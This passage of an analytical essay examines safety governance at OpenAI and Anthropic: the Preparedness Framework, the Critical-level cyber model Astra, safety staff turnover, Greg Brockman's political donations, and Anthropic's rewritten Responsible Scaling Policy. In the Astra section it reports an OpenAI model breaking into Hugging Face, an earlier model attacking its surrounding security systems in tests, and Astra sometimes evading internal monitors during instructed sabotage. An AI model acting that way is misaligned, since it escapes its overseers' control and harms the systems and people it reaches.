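5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can reject the group's advice and accept the remaining risk.
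6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has little formal power over the chief executive. He or his designee appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. The framework lets him act without waiting for the group, which cannot "filibuster". He also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after hearing the group's recommendation. The head of safety helps the group oversee the process but has no veto.

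The group's main protection is the written record of its work. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore leaves a record that directors can demand to see. This gives the group's members some informal influence, provided that directors ask for the record.

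OpenAI strengthened the last step in October 2025, when it finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the new company and appoints all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments on safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced that the Safety and Security Committee would belong to the Foundation and could order extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the framework's thresholds would permit the release. The company's directors must also decide safety and security questions by the mission alone, rather than weighing it against shareholders' interests as they usually would.

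The committee's new power will matter only if its members are willing to use it. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the Foundation's directors were as free to act as those who had fired Altman in 2023, but were "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon. He also said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

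OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later the company was still linking to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new Californian and European rules, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

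### Astra, the first model at the Critical level

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

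The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing any work on Astra that did not yet comply with new, stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted one large training run on 28 August. Staff also had to put Astra models through a new alignment test before using them internally, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

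Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

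OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Whoever approved the release therefore accepted a known weakness in one of the main safeguards.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. It immediately wrote stricter controls and stopped the work that failed to meet them, which is a reasonable way to interpret a rule that applies only until adequate safeguards exist. On 7 August it also only suspected that Astra was Critical. But the published framework gives detailed security requirements only for High models, and OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It released Astra before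 finishing the update, so outsiders had no published Critical standard for judging the safeguards.

The case provides less evidence about who influenced the decision. In its announcements of 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or name the person who approved the release. The safety staff may have persuaded reluctant executives to wait, or the executives may have wanted a delay anyway, since the Hugging Face break-in had already drawn public scrutiny and Altman was openly saying that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

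### Safety and research under one executive

OpenAI's safety leadership had changed only weeks before the Astra decision. Johannes Heidecke joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In early July 2026 Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarised reporting by Wired. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint, says that Glaese reports to Chen and puts Heidecke's departure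 at the end of July.

In arguing for the merger, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that first examines a finished model can recommend filters or a delay, but it cannot change how colleagues trained the model.

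Astra's development partly supports this argument. OpenAI attributed the model's better behaviour partly to changes in its training data and in how the company graded its answers during training. Safety staff can influence those choices only if they work closely with the researchers. The rules for Critical models also require safeguards during development. Glaese came to the job from alignment research, so the person in charge of safety has worked on it before.

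According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics of the merger say a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. The reporting line supports their view. Jain is responsible for safety alone, but she is an interim head two levels below Chen, so Altman may hear only the compromise that she, Glaese and Chen reach.

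The Safety Advisory Group offers another route to Altman, because its recommendations go to him or his designee. The merger may have weakened that route too. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group as a team of internal safety leaders. Some of those leaders may now report to Glaese, in which case they would be advising on models that their own manager had helped to develop.

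The merger may have changed less than it appears to. The Next Web counted it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, so Heidecke's independence may already have been limited. Within weeks of being created, the merged organisation delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which is some evidence that safety staff can still slow work down. But the break-in had made a delay unusually easy to justify. A better test would be whether the organisation could delay a profitable model with a less visible problem when nobody outside the company was asking questions.

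### The succession of safety leaders

The table lists the people who led OpenAI's main safety teams. The head of preparedness runs the tests for catastrophic capabilities, a separate job from head of safety systems.

| Team | Leader | Period | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both resigned and OpenAI closed the team |
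| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | October 2023 to July 2024 | He moved to other research at OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 2024 to spring 2025 | He moved to other work at OpenAI |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Named in February 2026 | |
| Safety Systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | She co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | He left OpenAI |
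| Safety Systems | Saachi Jain (interim) | From July 2026 | |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | He resigned and OpenAI closed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Late 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI closed the team and made him "chief futurist" |

Achiam resigned from his new role a few days before the news of Heidecke's departure, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been at OpenAI for less than a year, also left that summer. More safety staff left in October, including three whom OpenAI dismissed.

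These people left their posts for different reasons. Leike blamed the company's priorities, Weng started a business, and Madry and Quiñonero Candela stayed at OpenAI. Heidecke left after a reorganisation that made his job less independent, but the reports of his departure include no explanation from him. Commercial executives left too, with the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all departing within about a month in the summer of 2026. One of Axios' sources called the exits an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Showing that safety leaders leave unusually often would require comparing their rate of departure with that of other senior staff.

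OpenAI's response to each departure is more informative than the departure itself, because people resign for private reasons but the company decides whether to replace them. It replaced Weng and Heidecke from within, although Heidecke's successor was only an interim head. It closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness when their leaders left, and took most of a year to name a new head of preparedness after Quiñonero Candela. The company evidently thought it needed someone in charge of safeguards for its products, and was more willing to do without separate teams for long-term risks. Some of the long-term work may have continued elsewhere in the company, so it is unclear from the closures how much of it OpenAI stopped.

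Turnover probably also weakened whoever held the job. The head of safety has no veto and must rely on the chief executive's trust, which usually takes time to earn. When OpenAI faced its first Critical model in August 2026, Jain had been interim head for about a month. She may have argued her case well, but her short time in the post gave her little chance to build the authority that would make Altman reluctant to overrule her.

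## OpenAI's president: daily operations and political donations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has had much longer than Jain to earn Altman's trust, because he and Altman began planning the company in 2015. He lost his board seat in November 2023, so his authority now depends on what Altman delegates to him. In March 2026 he was reportedly spending most of his time writing code. By late August he was running daily operations, still as president.

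Brockman has also tried to influence AI policy with his own money. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a group that supports President Trump and promised $50 million to another that campaigns against strict AI regulation. They paid half of the $50 million. In June 2026, after employees objected, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more.

### Changing duties under one title

Brockman was OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer in October 2019 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). By 2023, Murati was chief technology officer and Brockman was president and chairman. He had given up a role that usually involves managing engineers for one with no standard duties, but he kept his vote on the board.

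Management does not seem to have attracted Brockman to OpenAI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after OpenAI announced Astra, he recalled choosing, in his last months as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, to start a new company rather than take "the manager route" there. He said he kept programming for almost a decade after becoming Stripe's chief technology officer.

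*OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported in August 2024 that Brockman had stepped away for a sabbatical. He returned later that year, according to *Greg Brockman Takes Direct Control of ChatGPT and Codex in OpenAI Reorg*. When Stratechery asked whether his leave was related to the events of November 2023, he talked about "interpersonal tensions" that the company had not dealt with early enough, but did not say why he had taken leave.

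After his return, Brockman led OpenAI's data-centre programme, which gave him a large part in supplying computing power, the company's scarcest resource. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips, its first training run on that scale, and had designed its own chip, called Jalapeño. He also said that the shortage of computing power was one reason the company had to drop projects. However, OpenAI's research heads, Pachocki and Chen, set the priorities for computing power within research, so the infrastructure job did not by itself let Brockman choose what the company worked on.

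*OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy that The Information updated on 26 March 2026, listed Brockman among the important people who did not appear immediately at the top. They wrote that he reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code. Palazzolo repeated that description in a version dated 16 July, but by then Brockman had been in charge of OpenAI's products for more than three months, and the description was probably out of date. In the Stratechery interview, he said that he hoped one day to spend another 12 or 24 hours absorbed in coding, but that he had come to enjoy helping the team instead.

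### The executives who left or changed roles

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of AGI deployment, ran the company's products until April 2026. She had joined in 2025 after leading the grocery-delivery company Instacart. In early April she told staff that a chronic illness had worsened and that she was taking several weeks of medical leave. Brockman took over the product organisation in her absence, according to the internal memo described in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

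The same memo moved Brad Lightcap from chief operating officer to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's technology. He would report directly to Altman. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took over most of his old duties. She shared oversight of business and operations with Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer.

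On 15 May OpenAI made Brockman's control of product strategy official, and he kept his infrastructure work. The company still expected Simo to return, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). She instead left in July for health reasons.

Stargate, the data-centre programme, also lost its leaders Peter Hoeschele, Shameez Hemani and Anuj Saharan to Meta, according to *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 智东西. The publication counted 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders between April and 13 July, including the heads of safety systems, video generation and scientific research. It also reported that Friar had lost influence over important financial decisions and that colleagues had left her out of some key meetings.

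| Executive | Role in March 2026 | What changed | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Head of AGI deployment, including products | Medical leave in April, departure in July | Brockman |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | Special projects under Altman from April, departure by mid-August | Dresser, with Friar and Kwon |
| Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | Wider duties from April, departure after a call from Brockman in August | Brockman was running daily operations by late August |
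| Peter Hoeschele | A leader of Stargate | Left for Meta between April and mid-July | |
| Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer | Stepped down in April to recover from cancer | Gary Briggs (interim) |
| Kevin Weil | Head of OpenAI for Science | Left between April and mid-July | |
| Bill Peebles | Head of the video generator Sora | Left between April and mid-July | |

*OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (24matins, 2026) reported that more than a dozen executives had left between January and the end of August. It linked the departures to Altman's efforts to cut costs and concentrate on profitable work before a possible stock-market listing in 2027. In *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up*, Hunt (2026) reported that Brockman played down concerns about the turnover. Hunt also mentioned a $7 billion offer to buy shares from employees. The offer may have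 made it easier for some senior people to leave by letting them sell part of their stake before any listing.

Parekh wrote that Brockman's responsibilities grew "with every departure". That describes the sequence well but does not establish that Brockman caused the departures. Brockman took over the product organisation because Simo was ill, and Rouch also stepped back for her health. According to Simo, Lightcap's new job suited his record as a dealmaker. Altman could have hired an outside successor to Simo, but he let Brockman's temporary role become permanent.

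Most of the evidence that Brockman was choosing executives himself comes from the summer. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, Brockman telephoned Dresser to tell her that her time was ending when she had been chief revenue officer for only eight months. He told Stratechery that building a new leadership team had been one of his main concerns that year, and that the right team for one phase of a company is sometimes wrong for the next. He had good reason to present the turnover as a plan, but he publicly took responsibility for it, so he probably helped decide who stayed. Altman presumably still had to approve the most senior changes.

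### Decisions reported as Brockman's

The best-documented decision is the merger of the teams behind ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Wired obtained Brockman's memo announcing it, and OpenAI confirmed his new role. He wrote that OpenAI was combining its product work "with maximum focus toward the agentic future", meaning products that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex, would lead the central part of the work, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*. OpenAI told Wired that Simo had worked directly with Brockman on the plan, so it was not his alone.

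In the Stratechery interview, Brockman defended the merger. He said OpenAI had been running one business for consumers and another for companies, and wanted to build one system for both. The interviewer suggested that a ChatGPT built on Codex might make more sense to OpenAI than to its customers. Brockman replied that the whole industry was moving from chat to agents, and that OpenAI had to help a billion users make the change. His answer shows that he understood and supported the plan, but he would probably have said the same if Simo had designed the merger.

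Brockman's part in cancelling Sora is less clear. He told Stratechery that the decision was painful but necessary, and said "we" had made it. But in March, before he took over products, Simo had told staff that the company should no longer let "side quests" distract it, and 智东西 credited her with leading the cuts. Brockman seems to have continued her policy.

Brockman also said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had used Astra to look for weaknesses in them. The Information's headline credits him with pushing the company towards cybersecurity, but the figure is his own, and he again said "we". The Hugging Face break-in had made some such response almost unavoidable, so another president might well have ordered it.

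When the interviewer pressed him on why OpenAI had not tested its defences earlier, Brockman said that some of the company's best engineers had started building a more secure test environment in the first quarter of the year. He conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time" for the larger effort, but added that weaker models would have achieved less.

### Where the money went

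Brockman's political donations gave him a way to influence AI policy that did not depend on Altman. Most of the money went to super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give directly to candidates.

In September 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Citing a filing, Field reported in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* that their gifts equalled the largest the group received and made up nearly a quarter of what it raised in six months. Brockman's largest previous political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to a summary of his Wired interview on the website Attack of the Fanboy.

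The couple promised their other $50 million to Leading the Future, a network that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the other main supporter. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and follow the approach of David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, who favoured light regulation of private companies.

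Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that federal filings show $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans. Their combined $25 million equaled about a third of the $75.8 million that the network's main super PAC had received by the end of June 2026. The other $25 million was due in the first quarter of 2026.

Leading the Future opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules or a halt to data centre construction, as Yildirim (2026) explains in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The group denies that it opposes all regulation, saying it supports federal rules and opposes policies that would stifle innovation.

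Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and he narrowly lost his primary. Yildirim counts this as a success for the group. But organisations that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, so his defeat is poor evidence that the bigger spender wins such races. Other candidates may still have concluded that sponsoring an AI bill would make them a target.

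Brockman told Wired that he wanted to influence AI policy and was not acting out of party loyalty. He connected the donations to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". According to Gizmodo's summary of the interview, he also wanted the government to support AI at a time when the technology was getting bad press. These reasons explain the donation to Leading the Future, which campaigns on AI, better than the gift to MAGA Inc., unless he hoped that gift would give him influence with the administration that sets federal AI policy.

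### Private money and company policy

OpenAI tried to distance itself from the donations on 1 June 2026. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said that employees could take part in politics as private citizens, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in that capacity. OpenAI also said that it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

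There are good reasons to accept this. The money was the Brockmans' own, and OpenAI applied the same rule to employees who gave to the other side. The company's policy also moved away from the group's. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state safety laws until Congress acted. According to Yildirim, he told reporters that month that the company was backing two bills that would require AI developers to undergo independent audits. If Brockman's donations had dictated OpenAI's policy, the company would hardly have supported state laws while the group he funded was attacking a politician for writing one.

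The separation is still weaker than OpenAI's statement suggests. Brockman justified the gifts by citing the company's mission, which makes them harder to treat as a private matter. He has also owned OpenAI shares, so a costly regulation could reduce his wealth along with the company's profits. Politicians who receive help from the group, or fear its opposition, know that one of its largest donors helps run OpenAI, and they cannot easily tell whether offending him would also offend the company.

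Brockman also deals with the same politicians in his role as an executive. *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reported that he and five other technology executives signed an AI safety agreement with Trump, promising to accept independent audits and to prevent AI systems from gaining unexpected access to computers. The article questioned how that commitment fitted with his gift to Leading the Future. These reports do not show that he received anything in return for the donations, but an official who met him on company business would still have known about the $25 million.

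Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that promotes disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that donations by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". He thought boards should consider possible damage to the company's reputation when an executive's private politics overlap with its business. This is probably the most realistic way to judge Brockman's donations, because customers, politicians and staff will connect them with OpenAI for as long as he is president, even if the company keeps his money out of its accounts and policy papers.

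Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that a campaign called QuitGPT said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. The figure is the campaign's own, and some of those people may not have cancelled. Even if they all did, they would make up about 0.07% of the billion users Brockman mentioned to Stratechery.

### The employees' campaign

Employees had no formal power over how Brockman spent his money, so they complained to people who might influence him. At a meeting in May 2026, they pressed Lehane about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. According to Stan, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees saw Brockman's gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In an interview that month, Brockman said he did not agree with all of Leading the Future's spending.

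Lovely reported that on 1 June Kwon gave employees a preview of the company's statement about political groups. The preview suggests that OpenAI wrote the statement partly for its own staff. Ten days after OpenAI published it, Brockman wrote to employees on the company's Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction "for people here". He said he had been thinking hard about how to "turn the ship", and that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

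By mid-July, seven employees had also together given more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules and was set up partly to oppose Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. He gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Bores and $28,000 to three candidates' campaigns. He told Wired that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

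Three alignment and safety researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave Guardrails $5,000 each. The donations show that several researchers were willing to oppose their president in public, but most of the money reflects one man's views. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, saw the donations as a good sign because OpenAI's staff evidently felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

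Brockman never publicly announced that he had stopped giving. The New York Times reported it on 30 September. Two days later, Lovely published an account based on internal messages, with a headline that employees had forced Brockman to back down. The Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم summarised the leaks in similar terms in *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026), attributing Brockman's retreat in the headline to fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic.

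### How much the employees changed

Brockman's message is the best evidence that the employees influenced him. He wrote it months before it leaked, it was somewhat embarrassing, and the only harm he mentioned was to the company and its staff. The threat of departures was also believable, because more than 700 employees had threatened to leave in 2023 and by 2026 Anthropic was an obvious place for researchers worried about safety to go. Guardrails Alliance likewise said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, though it had an interest in claiming a victory.

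The dates complicate this account. In February Leading the Future told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. The money had not arrived by then, and employees did not question Lehane at the meeting until May. Brockman may already have had doubts about the group, or he may have been responding to earlier complaints that did not become public. If the employees' donations to Guardrails became known only in July, they cannot explain the decision, because he had told staff about it a month earlier.

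Outside pressure probably mattered too. Yildirim describes a public that had turned sharply against AI and data centres, which made Leading the Future an embarrassing ally. In September more than 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse its money. Their letter came too late to affect Brockman's June message, but it gave him another reason not to change his mind again. The evidence better supports the claim that employees contributed to the decision than the claim that they forced it.

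If the employees' complaints contributed to Brockman's decision to withhold $25 million, they had far more effect than the employees' donations, because that sum was more than 100 times what the seven had given to Guardrails. But it was also an easy concession for Brockman to make. He saved a large sum, kept his job and did not have to change any product. Leading the Future had already received the first $25 million, along with $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, so it could continue without the money he withheld.

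The employees had less visible effect on OpenAI's own politics. In its June statement, the company publicly assured them that Leading the Future did not speak for it, and it later supported safety laws, which was closer to what the critics wanted. By then, however, the Hugging Face break-in had increased the pressure on OpenAI to accept regulation, so it might have supported those laws anyway. The company also continued to support data centre construction, one of Leading the Future's causes. According to Yildirim, Axios reported in late September that OpenAI was backing a new organisation, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which would work with local politicians to prevent bans on building data centres.

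## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the rewriting of its safety policy

Anthropic gives one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a written power that OpenAI's heads of safety lack. He approves decisions to develop or release models under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. He and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also propose amendments to the policy.

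In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards with commitments that depend largely on what its competitors do. In November it announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Three months earlier, it had publicly described the speedup as smaller than an outside evaluator later judged it to be.

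### What the officer decides

Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders have been its Responsible Scaling Officer. Sam McCandlish, then the chief technology officer, held the role until October 2024, when Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would succeed him. McCandlish held it again by November 2026, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A co-founder is harder for a chief executive to ignore than a hired safety manager. But both men also had senior technical jobs, which may have given them reasons to want the research to move quickly.

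Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy involves the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. It also requires a risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the models' benefits justify those dangers.

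| Decision | Who decides | Part played by the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| What an unclear rule in the policy means | The officer | None specified |
| Whether a major contract is consistent with the policy | The officer | None specified |
| Whether a risk report is adequate, and what to develop or release as a result | The chief executive and the officer | Both bodies receive the decision, the report and internal criticism of it |
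| Whether to proceed when the case rests heavily on competitors posing similar risks | The chief executive and the officer | Both bodies must approve the report |
| Whether to change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The board consults the Trust |
| Who reviews a risk report from outside | Anthropic | The company consults the board and needs the Trust's approval |

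The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between Amodei and the officer. A risk report needs approval from both, so the officer should be able to delay a release by withholding his approval. However, he is only "a designated member of staff", and the policy does not specify who designates him or who can remove him. If Amodei can remove him, Amodei could get around a refusal by replacing him.

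Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. They can send the report to the officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to him. If it concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic must investigate the reports and give the board a quarterly update on all of them, including those it could not substantiate. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

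At least 200 employees also receive each risk report without redactions, so they can judge whether the public version leaves out anything important. Before July 2026, the policy promised the full report to all staff with regular security clearance. These arrangements help employees expose breaches of the rules, but are of little use to someone who thinks the rules themselves have become too weak, because a properly approved amendment is not a breach.

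### How the policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls, and Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards.

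| | First version, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic will delay in certain circumstances that depend on its competitors |
| Evidence of danger | Tests specified in advance | A broader argument about capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk |
| Frequency | A full assessment every three months | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
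| Required protections | Lists of specific controls | A strong argument that the risk is contained, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone |

Anthropic loosened some of its rules after failing to comply with them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that these failures had created minimal risk at most. The new version of the policy extended the interval between assessments to six months and removed the fixed margin. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the short interval had led to rushed tests, but the changes also made it easier for the company to comply.

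The promise to hold back unsafe models remained in place after those changes, but it was less absolute than critics and admirers sometimes assumed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to respond to a missing safeguard by promptly reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" until the full protection was ready. In earlier versions, Anthropic also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

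### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic removed the promise because of what it called a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

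The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, the industry recommendations include security against the most capable states and internal controls strong enough to restrict even a company's chief executive. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans include a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that the company grades its progress against but does not treat as hard commitments.

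What remains of the old promise applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's duties depend on the competition:

- If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
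- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires a delay when competitors have comparable models and poor safeguards. Anthropic was worried about this situation, which is probably also the most dangerous one for everybody else. The policy's main check in such a case is that the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best.

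Anthropic gives these reasons in the company's name, so it is unclear from them which executive first argued for the rewrite or whether anyone opposed it. Under the procedure for changing the policy, Amodei and the officer, who was probably Kaplan at the time, would have proposed the new version, and the board would have approved it after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, both men supported the change, at least formally, and most directors accepted it. The board did not need the Trust's consent, and the policy does not require the company to publish the trustees' advice.

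### Whether the people bound by a promise should rewrite it

Critics object that a promise offers little protection if the people it binds can change it. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would be very expensive, which is also when executives have the strongest reasons to reinterpret or remove it. Publishing every amendment makes the changes visible, but Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may learn of a weaker commitment too late to argue against it.

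Anthropic responds that it always described the policy as a living document, because nobody could foresee in 2023 which tests and safeguards would make sense later. It also argues that binding rules should come from outside bodies with authority over every leading developer, preferably through national regulation, and that in the meantime a promise that made the world less safe would not be worth keeping. GovAI partly agreed, concluding that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. But it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the roadmaps and risk reports still relied largely on self-reporting.

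Anthropic has a reasonable argument for changing the promise, but a weaker one for letting the board and two executives decide on the change. The company could have required the Trust's consent for any amendment that weakened a commitment and still kept the policy flexible. It took a smaller step in that direction in April 2026, when version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Trustees who dislike an amendment can also elect different directors, but that would not by itself undo the amendment.

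### The threshold for automated AI research

The policy's threshold for automated AI research was a difficult test for the officer, because it depends on a forecast as well as a measurement. Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress might accelerate dramatically, which has a more complicated definition:

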